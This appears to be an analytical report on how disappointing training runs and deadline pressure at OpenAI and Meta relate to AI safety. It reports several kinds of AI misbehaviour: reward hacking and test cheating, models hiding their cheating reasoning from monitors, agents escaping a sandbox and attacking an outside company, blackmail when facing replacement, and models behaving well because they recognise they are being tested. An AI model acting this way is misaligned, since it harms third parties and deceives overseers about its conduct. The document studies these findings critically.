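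An inquiry into an accident can't show how often similar pressure ends without one. The shuttle flew 113 missions through Columbia's last flight, and two ended in disaster. Many of the other 111 also flew on tight schedules with known faults. If nine out of ten large projects run under deadline pressure, investigators will find it in about nine out of ten disasters even if it does no harm. The same caution applies to warnings, including those that OpenAI staff have made public, because investigators search for ignored warnings after a crash but hardly anyone collects the ones that came before a safe flight.

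The Challenger accident also led to scrutiny of safety waivers for two other shuttle flights. NASA had planned to carry a rocket called Centaur, full of volatile fuel, in the shuttle's cargo bay on both flights in May 1986. If NASA missed that launch period, it would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again. Officials had granted several safety waivers and had left out some planned improvements to save time. After Challenger, NASA set aside more than $75 million to make the two rockets safer. The Presidential Commission wrote that nobody would ever know whether the safety reviewers would have let the original versions fly. If those versions had flown without an accident, there would probably have been no inquiry into the waivers.

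## OpenAI from Orion to GPT-5.2

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's disappointing training runs comes from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously, which is weaker evidence than testimony to an accident inquiry. OpenAI has confirmed parts of the story, usually at a product launch, when it had a reason to sound confident. The two main episodes are Orion, whose training reportedly went badly in 2024, and the "code red" of December 2025, which followed a strong release from Google.

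### Orion's training

Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had already scrapped a model called Arrakis by mid-2023 because it did not meet expectations. Arrakis would have let OpenAI run ChatGPT more cheaply, and its failure reportedly disappointed some executives at Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor.

Orion was a much larger project. Microsoft had expected to see it around the middle of 2024, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*. By that December, OpenAI had carried out at least two large runs. Each time, new problems arose and the model fell short of what researchers had hoped for. All of this comes from anonymous people close to the project. PYMNTS asked OpenAI about the report but had received no reply when it published.

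These accounts describe hopes, so they don't establish that Orion fell short of a forecast. The complaint that Orion improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 doesn't establish this either, since a scaling law can predict a smaller gain. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, staff also said that Orion matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05, quadrupling compute over the rest of the run removes about 7% of the reducible loss. Epoch AI says that OpenAI historically used about 100 times more compute for each GPT generation, which would remove about 21%. The last three quarters of Orion's run should therefore have brought only about a third of a normal generation's improvement. This estimate is rough, because loss partway through a run is not a reliable guide to the final result. Staff probably had other reasons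 to be disappointed, since they also described new problems in each run.

OpenAI's researchers reportedly decided they needed better and more varied data. Pretraining on text from other models had made Orion too much like those models, so the company hired people to write new code and solve maths problems. This was slow. The Journal estimated that even 1,000 people writing 5,000 words a day each would need months to produce a billion tokens. GPT-4 had trained on an estimated 13 trillion, so a billion more would add less than 0.01%. So little new data could help only if it was much more useful than ordinary text.

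In the same period, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly, "There is no wall." He was talking about scaling in general, and his statement neither confirms nor rules out a bad training run.

The Journal also reported that executives would decide whether the model deserved the name GPT-5 largely on gut feeling. Without a fixed threshold, a company has no score to manipulate, but also nothing to stop it from rationalizing a launch. The executives seem to have resisted that temptation, at least over the name.

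### From GPT-4.5 to a smaller GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) cites two former employees who said the company had originally intended it to be GPT-5. OpenAI did not say this, but it lowered expectations. Altman warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks", and OpenAI wrote in the accompanying paper that it was not a frontier model, then deleted that line within hours.

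GPT-4.5's shortfall against competing models is easier to establish, because users could compare the models themselves. It beat OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o by a wide margin on general knowledge. But many early users found it worse at maths, coding and logic than OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, and than R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also appeared to trail Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out that week.

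A reasoning model writes out a series of steps before it answers. OpenAI makes one by training a pretrained model with reinforcement learning, which makes steps that lead to correct answers more likely. Two weeks before GPT-4.5 came out, Altman announced that it would be OpenAI's last non-reasoning model and that GPT-5 would combine quick answers with step-by-step reasoning. He promised GPT-5 in "weeks/months", and OpenAI released it on August 7, almost six months after the announcement.

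Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has published no figure for either. OpenAI probably still spent more on developing GPT-5 in total, including experiments, because its overall budget for research and development compute was growing. Epoch AI, working from press reports, puts that budget at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

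Cost explains much of OpenAI's shift to post-training. On Epoch AI's figures of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training, tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost another $4 million. Epoch AI thinks that tripling post-training was by then at least as useful. Any lab that knew this would have moved money to post-training, even if its last big run had gone well.

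This kind of post-training could not stay cheap for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs could increase it tenfold every four months. At that rate, a $2 million run would grow to $200 million after eight months, and tripling it again would cost as much as tripling the pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-5's successor to use more compute again.

Before GPT-5 came out, the technology publication The Information reported that it would be a modest step, much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to a summary in The Decoder. But Epoch AI judged the released model to be state of the art, so it is a poor example of a shortfall.

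### The code red

On December 1, 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He wrote that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and that OpenAI would delay other projects to improve it, according to a report by The Information summarised in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025).

Most of the detail comes from anonymous sources. *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (Bloomberg, 2025) cites them in reporting that Altman wanted a "surge" of work on ChatGPT. The delayed projects included advertising and autonomous agents. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* cites a Wall Street Journal report that adds the video app Sora 2 and work towards artificial general intelligence to the list. These accounts don't list safety research among the delayed projects,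 though work on general intelligence could include some of it. Whether safety researchers ever received the 20% of compute that OpenAI promised them in 2023 is a separate question.

OpenAI's executives have confirmed the code red. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had declared code reds before to get staff to drop less important tasks and concentrate on one goal (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). This makes the December memo look less like panic, but it also means staff may work under this kind of pressure fairly often.

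OpenAI had fallen behind a rival, but no report says that one of its training runs had just failed. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.1 scored 70 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 73 on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI was also worried about ChatGPT's traffic and its share of the consumer market. Although it had 800 million weekly users, it put much of its other work on hold.

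OpenAI's response fits threat rigidity quite well, since leadership cancelled side projects and concentrated on the product that had made the company successful. It fits the theory of aspiration levels less well, because that theory predicts more adventurous research, and Altman delayed some of the more adventurous projects.

### Two accounts of GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, ten days after the code red memo. 9to5Mac wrote that the code red would bring the next model out sooner than expected, citing a report in The Verge that OpenAI had chosen December 9 for the release. Some employees reportedly asked for a later date so they could improve the model, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. GPT-5.2 came out 29 days after GPT-5.1, which had followed GPT-5 by 97 days.

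OpenAI's executives denied rushing GPT-5.2. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said the model had been in development "for many months" and that the code red had helped with the release but did not explain its timing. It also reports that other companies had been trying the model for "several weeks", which would mean that it existed before the memo. *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (Axios, 2025) reports that executives also told reporters that OpenAI develops several releases at once. Parallel development would shorten the gap between releases without anyone hurrying.

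The two accounts are mostly compatible. OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.2 in ten days, and it promised in the memo to release a new reasoning model the following week. The model's results also suggest that it took longer. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorisation, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 52.9%, against 17.6% for the equivalent version of GPT-5.1. But a company can spend months on a model and still release it a few weeks before its engineers think it is ready, and the reports suggest that OpenAI did this.

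The reports don't show that OpenAI skipped any safety tests. Employees reportedly wanted time to improve the model, which is different from wanting time to check whether it was dangerous. OpenAI's account doesn't settle the matter either, because the outside testers it named were business customers, such as Notion, Shopify and Zoom, who were testing whether the model was useful. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols. Checking that would require knowing how many days safety testers had with the final version, and how many they had with GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

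The code red was also short. Altman later said Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, and he expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. GPT-5.2 had by then tied Gemini 3 Pro on the Intelligence Index.

Inside Telecom's *OpenAI Races Ahead in a Code Red Push for GPT-5.2* reports that staff worried about the company's growing reliance on user feedback, after earlier versions of ChatGPT had become too agreeable when OpenAI trained them heavily on it. The claim comes from one trade publication and needs better support. If it is right, the pressure changed what OpenAI trained its model to do, and a longer test period would not have undone that.

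### How scores teach a model to cheat

When user approval is the score, a model can raise it by flattering people instead of helping them. The same kind of reward hacking can happen when a computer does the scoring.

Suppose that a model attempts a programming task many times, and a computer scores each attempt by running a few tests on the code. Most attempts try to solve the problem. A few cheat, for instance by recognising the tests and printing the answers that they expect. In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, each round of training changes the ratio of cheating attempts to honest ones as follows:

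new ratio = old ratio × e^(k(c − h))

Here c is the average score of the cheating attempts, h is the average score of the honest ones, and k is how strongly each round changes the model. The formula has no term for what the designers wanted, so cheating spreads if it scores higher than honest attempts.

Suppose cheating earns 0.9 on average, honest work earns 0.3, k is 0.1, and the model starts by cheating in 1% of its attempts. After 77 rounds, it cheats about half the time. On an easier task, where honest work earns 0.8, this takes about 460 rounds. Cheating therefore spreads fastest on tasks the model can't yet do properly.

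A disappointing pretraining run can therefore directly make a model less honest. If the weaker model's honest attempts earn a reward of only 0.2, cheating reaches half of all attempts in 66 rounds instead of 77. The difference is modest, and tripling reinforcement learning in response to the bad run would probably do more damage.

A lab can also use a monitor to look for cheating. If the monitor gives the cheats it catches a score of zero, cheating stops spreading in this example once the monitor catches more than two thirds of cheats. If it scores them −1, catching about a third is enough. But the formula treats all cheating as equally easy to spot. In practice some kinds are harder to detect, and training against the monitor leaves the ones it misses. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), monitors are usually people or other language models, and both can be unreliable.

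OpenAI ran into this problem in research it published in March 2025. A reasoning model being trained on programming tasks had learned to cheat, for example by making a program exit before all the tests could run. A second model caught most of the cheating by reading the first model's written reasoning. When the researchers penalised the first model for reasoning about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

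### Cheating rates, 2025 to 2026

Outside testers soon found the same behaviour in models OpenAI had released. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that o3 cheated in about 30% of attempts at one set of AI research tasks and in less than 1% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. The model could see the scoring code in the first set, which METR thought was the likely reason for the difference.

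Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, told OpenAI's models to win a chess game against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports, from August 2025 results, that the earlier o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of 123 runs, while o3 hacked it in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. In the formula's terms, honest play earned nothing, so these rates apply to an extreme case, not to ordinary work.

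By 2026 testers were reporting that every lab's models cheated. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran each model 475 times on hacking exercises with clear limits. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 broke the limits in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, differences small enough to be chance. Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus broke them in 9.1%. Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check because, according to AISI, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

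METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol looked worse. Forkast reports that METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated before. The model's cheating rate was about average for OpenAI in one test and a record in METR's, so a cheating rate is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

Agents' expectations about what will happen to their work also matter. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. When the agents were told only that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work they could copy.

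The most recent comparison comes from Gray Swan, an AI security company that launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests, on December 1, 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared folder and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

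| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
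| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The ranking near the top is uncertain. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may be nearly as good as the OpenAI models or clearly worse. The gap between 4% and 50% is far too wide to be due to chance. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

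OpenAI's newest models therefore do best on a problem that its reasoning models were notorious for the year before. (GPT-6.1 Astra, the predecessor of the top-scoring model, is one of the models that labs held back in 2026.) The scores can't be compared directly with METR's or Palisade's because the tasks differ. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than in real use.

The harm reward hacking does can also matter more than how often it happens. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking benchmark escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. So reward hacking has already harmed an outside company, though it is still unclear how much of it resulted from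 a disappointing training run.

### Did Orion cause the turn to reinforcement learning?

The dates don't fit very well with the idea that OpenAI turned to reinforcement learning to make up for Orion's failure, which is the first step in a simple story that ends with its models learning to cheat. OpenAI published research on training models to reason through maths problems step by step in May 2023, and in September 2024 it released a preview of o1, which it had built on GPT-4o, not on Orion. A reasoning model takes many months to develop, so OpenAI must have committed people and computing to the method before it knew how the later Orion run would turn out.

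The failure of Arrakis by the middle of 2023 probably didn't start the search for reasoning models. Arrakis was an attempt to make ChatGPT cheaper to run, so its failure would have been a reason to look for other savings. Reasoning models usually cost more to run because they write so much before answering.

OpenAI also had good reasons to expand reinforcement learning that were unrelated to Orion. Spending $4 million for the benefit of $400 million is attractive even to a company whose runs are going well. Once DeepSeek and Anthropic had strong reasoning models, OpenAI needed one too. Other labs' choices would be a useful comparison if their pretraining had gone smoothly, but anonymous staff at Google and Anthropic also described disappointing runs in late 2024.

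Orion probably affected the timing and extent of the change. If it had been a clear success, OpenAI could have released it as GPT-5 and added reasoning later. Instead, the company announced an end to models without reasoning and put its effort into a smaller model than Orion. That may have brought heavy reinforcement learning into its main product some months earlier than otherwise, though OpenAI would probably have adopted the method before long anyway.

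Pretraining continued to work after the turn to reinforcement learning. Google partly credited better pretraining for Gemini 3, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-5.2. OpenAI may have drawn too broad a conclusion from Orion, or it may have fixed whatever went wrong with that model.

The second step, from reinforcement learning to cheating, has better support but depends heavily on how a lab does the training. AISI concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially affect cheating, and that raw capability is not the only cause (quoted in The Decoder). Gray Swan also found wide variation. The leading labs all use reinforcement learning, but their models' cheating rates range from 0.8% to 62.8%, and Google's models alone cover most of that range. Evidently, a lab can use reinforcement learning without producing a model that cheats half the time.

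A disappointing run could still matter here if it leaves staff less time to write scoring programs that are hard to fool, read samples of what the model did and repair the tasks it learned to exploit. A team that needs a better model by next month might skip some of this work, and the model's benchmark scores could even rise as a result. The reports on OpenAI don't show that this happened in 2025. It would help to know how many cheating attempts its staff found and removed from the training of o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and how much time they had to look.

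## Meta from Llama 4 to Muse

Meta's setback is easier to study than OpenAI's because more of it happened in public. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that disappointed many users. A year later, a new lab at Meta released Muse Spark. Meta published safety documents with both releases, so outsiders can compare what it disclosed before and after the failure.

### Llama 4 and Behemoth

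Meta had reportedly delayed Llama 4 several times because it missed the company's technical targets, according to The Letter Two's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick* (2025). On April 5, 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, with open weights, meaning that anyone could download and modify them. It also announced a much larger third model, Behemoth, which was "still training".

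Meta wrote in its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and maths benchmarks. Six weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers were struggling to improve it substantially. Meta had planned to release Behemoth in April, then in June, and had now postponed it to the autumn or later. Some developers doubted that it would live up to Meta's public claims, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms*. Meta did not comment. Lockwood writes in *Llama 4*, a page of technical notes, that Meta abandoned Behemoth because it performed poorly.

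The run probably cost little by Meta's standards. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters at a time, and Meta's training data came to more than 30 trillion tokens, which gives about 5 × 10^25 operations. Meta reported a speed of 390 trillion operations a second per chip. At that rate, pretraining would have taken about 37 million chip-hours, or seven weeks on Meta's 32,000 chips, and cost about $75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

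This estimate leaves out the cost of experiments and of post-training, which Meta had to redesign for a model of that size. Even so, $75 million is about 0.1% of the $72 billion in capital spending that Meta planned for 2025 (Nusca, 2025, *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*). Meta also recovered some of the cost by distilling Behemoth into Maverick.

### A special version for the leaderboard

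LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A model's score depends on how often it wins and how strong its opponents are. A model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64% of the time.

Meta's launch post gave an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, which put it in second place. The downloadable Maverick was a different model. On April 8, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The experimental model consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena added the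 downloadable version, it ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta included the word "Experimental" in the ranked model's name and that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions. But anyone who saw the ranking and then downloaded Maverick got a model that voters liked much less.

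### Why the best of 27 scores too high

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena just before the launch, or 43 including the arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had tested 10 variants on the main leaderboard and OpenAI two. Providers did not have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

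Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result, because each score comes from a limited number of votes and so includes some luck. If N equally good models have random errors with a standard deviation of σ, the highest score will on average be too high by

σ × m(N)

where m is about 1.5 for 10 models, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50, assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution.

Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. If someone entered 27 identical models, the highest score would therefore be about 22 points too high on average.

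Real variants also differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(11² + 15²), or about 19, and the highest of 27 is about 37 points above average. About 24 of those points reflect voters' real preference for the model, and 13 are luck. New votes after the release would remove only the 13 points of luck.

LMArena relied on this distinction in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimated that luck added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this boost would disappear as more votes came in. It also said that helping labs find their best model was good, and that any provider could test as many variants as the system had room for. For providers that had tested more than 10 variants at once, it promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

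LMArena also objected, fairly, that the boost in the paper's simulation depended on how much the researchers had assumed the variants would differ. Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, which can't both follow from the same assumption. Several of the researchers also disclose that they work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. But Willison complained that LMArena's first reply had ignored what he thought was the paper's most interesting point, that companies could hide the scores of the variants they did not choose.

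The fall from second place to 32nd was too large for luck to explain. Meta had submitted a different model from the one it released, and more votes would only have confirmed that people liked the submitted one. The statistical problem would still matter for safety. If a lab trains 27 versions of a model and releases whichever does best on an honesty test, the score will overstate that version's honesty. Retesting the chosen version on new questions would remove the part of the score that is due to luck.

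### Denials and admissions

Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, denied a different accusation, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions used to test it. "That's simply not true and we would never do that," he wrote, as quoted in ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. He blamed the uneven quality users had noticed on early problems at the companies hosting the models, and said Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready.

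In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. This doesn't contradict Al-Dahle, since a team can pick a different model for each test without training any of them on the answers. LeCun had spent more than a decade at Meta, but he was starting his own company and openly criticized how Meta ran its AI work.

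This shows that people at a lab under pressure presented test results misleadingly even on a public leaderboard, where LMArena could compare the two versions. These events did not involve safety tests.

### A new laboratory

The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes LeCun as saying that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. The Wall Street Journal had reported in May 2025 that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team for the lack of progress on Behemoth.

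In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He and Zuckerberg recruited researchers from rival labs with pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). In March 2026 Meta set up another AI engineering group that did not report to Wang. Many observers saw this as a hedge against his unit failing.

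Meta's response to the disappointing run looks more like a bold search for a fix than like threat rigidity. Meta's stake in Scale AI alone cost about 190 times the estimated cost of pretraining Behemoth. Meta also replaced the leadership and spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining methods. By its own account in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), it could then match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta based this figure on a scaling law fitted to small models, and such forecasts can be wrong.

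### Avocado and Muse Spark

In March 2026 the New York Times, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Meta had delayed the new laboratory's model, code-named Avocado, from mid-March until at least May. In internal tests, Avocado had beaten Google's Gemini 2.5 but not Gemini 3.0, and had trailed the leading models in reasoning, programming and writing. Meta's leaders discussed temporarily licensing Gemini from Google, according to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*.

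Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, about three and a half weeks after Avocado's original release date. The launch post did not use the name Avocado, but Muse Spark is probably the same model or a close version of it. Meta acknowledged that Muse Spark was weak at coding and at long autonomous tasks. It scored 89.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions, while the leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI scored between 92.7% and 94.3%.

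Muse Spark may not have been Avocado. The Times had reported that Avocado would not be ready before May, and Meta described Muse Spark as "small and fast by design" and said larger models were still in development. Avocado could have been one of those.

If they are the same model, Meta released it earlier than the press expected, even though it still trailed its rivals. That would be worrying if Meta had cut its tests short to do so, but Meta's documents don't give the number of days testers had. Alternatively, Meta may have improved the model faster than its staff predicted, or the newspaper's sources may have been wrong about the date.

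### Two sets of safety documents

Meta's launch post for Llama 4 had a short section on safeguards, describing filters that developers could add and automated attacks Meta had used to probe the models. It included figures on political bias, such as how often Llama 4 refused to discuss contentious topics, but no results from tests of dangerous abilities. The accompanying model card named chemical, biological and similar weapons, child safety and cyberattacks as critical risks, according to a copy of its text kept by ConductAtlas.

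Meta published far more about Muse Spark. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is more than 150 pages long and compares the model with its rivals on dozens of tests, including some where it did badly. In one test, a model acting as a company's email agent learned that the company planned to replace it or had a goal that conflicted with its own. Muse Spark took a harmful action, such as blackmail, in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta said this risk did not yet apply because it was not releasing Muse Spark as that kind of agent.

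The report also followed a revised safety framework. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta announced that its Frontier AI Framework had become the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The new version added a section on loss of control, the risk that people can no longer oversee or correct an AI system. The framework applies to both open and closed models, and Meta promised safety reports that would explain its release decisions.

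Under this framework, Meta judged that Muse Spark without safeguards probably posed a "high risk" of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Meta then trained the model to refuse such requests, added monitoring, and concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable.

For cyberattacks, Meta relied partly on the argument that Muse Spark's weakness at hacking limited the damage an attacker could do with it. The model solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while Anthropic had reported 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly the same set. The argument no longer held three months later, in July, when Muse Spark 1.1 scored 92.9%. Meta reported in the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a "high risk" before safeguards.

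| | Llama 4 | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | April 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Who could use it | Anyone could download it | Users of Meta's AI assistant and selected partners | Users of Meta's AI assistant and outside developers |
| Main safety document | Model card and part of launch post | Report of more than 150 pages | Report of about 110 pages |
| Chemical and biological risk before safeguards | No rating in launch post | High | High |
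| Cyber risk before safeguards | No rating in launch post | Moderate or lower | Possibly high |
| Cybench score | None in launch post | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Harmful actions in the email test | None in launch post | 47.7% | 1.1% |

The last row is encouraging, because Meta fixed a disclosed problem before giving outside developers tools for building agents. But the email test is public, so the fall from 47.7% to 1.1% could also mean that the newer model recognises the test.

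The disclosure has gaps too. Meta's April 8 launch post referred readers to the full report, but the version on Meta's website is dated April 28, so it is unclear how much of the report readers had on launch day. According to the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta ran only a "targeted subset" of the original tests on Contemplating, a more capable mode in which several copies of Muse Spark reason in parallel.

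### A model that recognises tests

Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined a nearly finished version of Muse Spark before the launch. It found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had ever observed, meaning the model often recognised that it was being tested. Muse Spark called some scenarios "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should be honest because it was being evaluated. Its good behaviour in tests therefore might not carry over to ordinary use.

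Meta then checked the reasoning that Muse Spark wrote during other tests for signs that it suspected a test. On average, these signs appeared in 17.6% of cases on public benchmarks and in 1.0% on Meta's internal ones. Meta suggested that the training data had included text about the public benchmarks, or that the internal scenarios looked more realistic. Muse Spark sometimes named Apollo, so the training data may also have included text about that company's work.

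Meta compared cases in which the model voiced suspicion with cases in which it didn't, to see whether suspicion changed the model's behaviour. It reported a statistically significant difference in 3 of 20 evaluations, but the detailed analysis gives the figure as 3 of 10 and lists only nine. The evaluations left out are presumably those in which the model never voiced suspicion, and omitting them makes the proportion look about twice as high.

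Not all three differences were small. One test includes questions that can't be answered from the information given. Muse Spark correctly declined to answer 82% of the time when it voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and 57% of the time when it didn't. In another test, Meta asked about missing images, and the model invented an answer 14% of the time when it voiced suspicion and 32% when it didn't.

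The model voiced suspicion that it was being tested too rarely to change the overall scores much. In the first test it did so in 8.5% of cases. Even if suspicion caused the whole difference in scores between those cases and the rest, it raised the average only from 57% to about 59%. Its effect may have been smaller, since a question that obviously looks like a test may also be easier to handle. The larger uncertainty, which Meta acknowledged, is that a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

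Meta concluded that evaluation awareness was "not a blocking concern" for the release, partly because the model rarely said it suspected a test when it was being tested for dangerous abilities. That argument is reasonable for those tests but weaker for honesty, because Apollo also found that Muse Spark schemed much more often when it had a strong goal and favourable conditions, though only to a limited extent in realistic settings. Meta had little evidence of how a model this suspicious would behave when it was sure nobody was testing it.

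### Why Meta disclosed more

Meta's disclosure clearly improved after Llama 4, but the failure may not have caused the improvement. Since January 2026 a California law has required large AI developers to publish safety information with new frontier models, so Meta would have had to produce some kind of report anyway. The law is a less convincing explanation for the report's detail, because Meta could probably have complied without a table showing that its model resorted to blackmail and similar actions far more often than two of its rivals.

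New staff may explain more of that. Meta had recruited heavily from labs that already published long system cards, and a safety team within the new laboratory wrote the report. If so, Llama 4's failure did help, because it led to the reorganisation that brought them in. But Meta might eventually have hired them anyway, and Muse Spark also needed more explanation because it was a more dangerous model.

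The move to closed models probably affected Meta's release decision more than it affected how much Meta disclosed. People who download a model can strip out its safeguards, so a company that judges its model high risk without them has a good reason to keep the weights private, but no obvious reason to publish bad results. Muse Spark 1.1 is a partial check, since Meta opened it to outside developers and again published a long report, this time with a worse cyber rating. A better test would be a new open model of similar ability, which Meta has said it hopes to release.

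A longer report also doesn't necessarily leave outsiders better informed. Any researcher could download Llama 4 and test it without asking Meta. At first, most people could use Muse Spark only through Meta's own products, so they depended much more on what Meta and its chosen testers reported. Besides Apollo, the testers included Irregular, a security firm that tested the model's hacking ability, according to Help Net Security's *Meta’s Muse Spark takes AI a step closer to personal superintelligence* (2026).

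On October 12, 2026, Meta introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, its most capable models so far, and claimed leading results on tasks for AI agents. In November, Muse Wonder scored 44 on the current version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Eighteen months after Llama 4, and after spending many billions of dollars, Meta still trailed a rival, at least on that index, and so had a reason to hurry.

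## Reports from Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI

Outsiders know less about setbacks at Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek than about those at Meta. Most of the evidence comes from a few anonymous people who spoke to one newspaper or news agency, whose story others then summarised. Elon Musk, by contrast, announces many of xAI's delays himself.

### Google

In November 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing three people, that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. A spokesman for Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, said the lab was "pleased with the progress", according to a copy of the article on TechCentral. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that Google had also been disappointed by pretraining on synthetic data, such as text written by other models.

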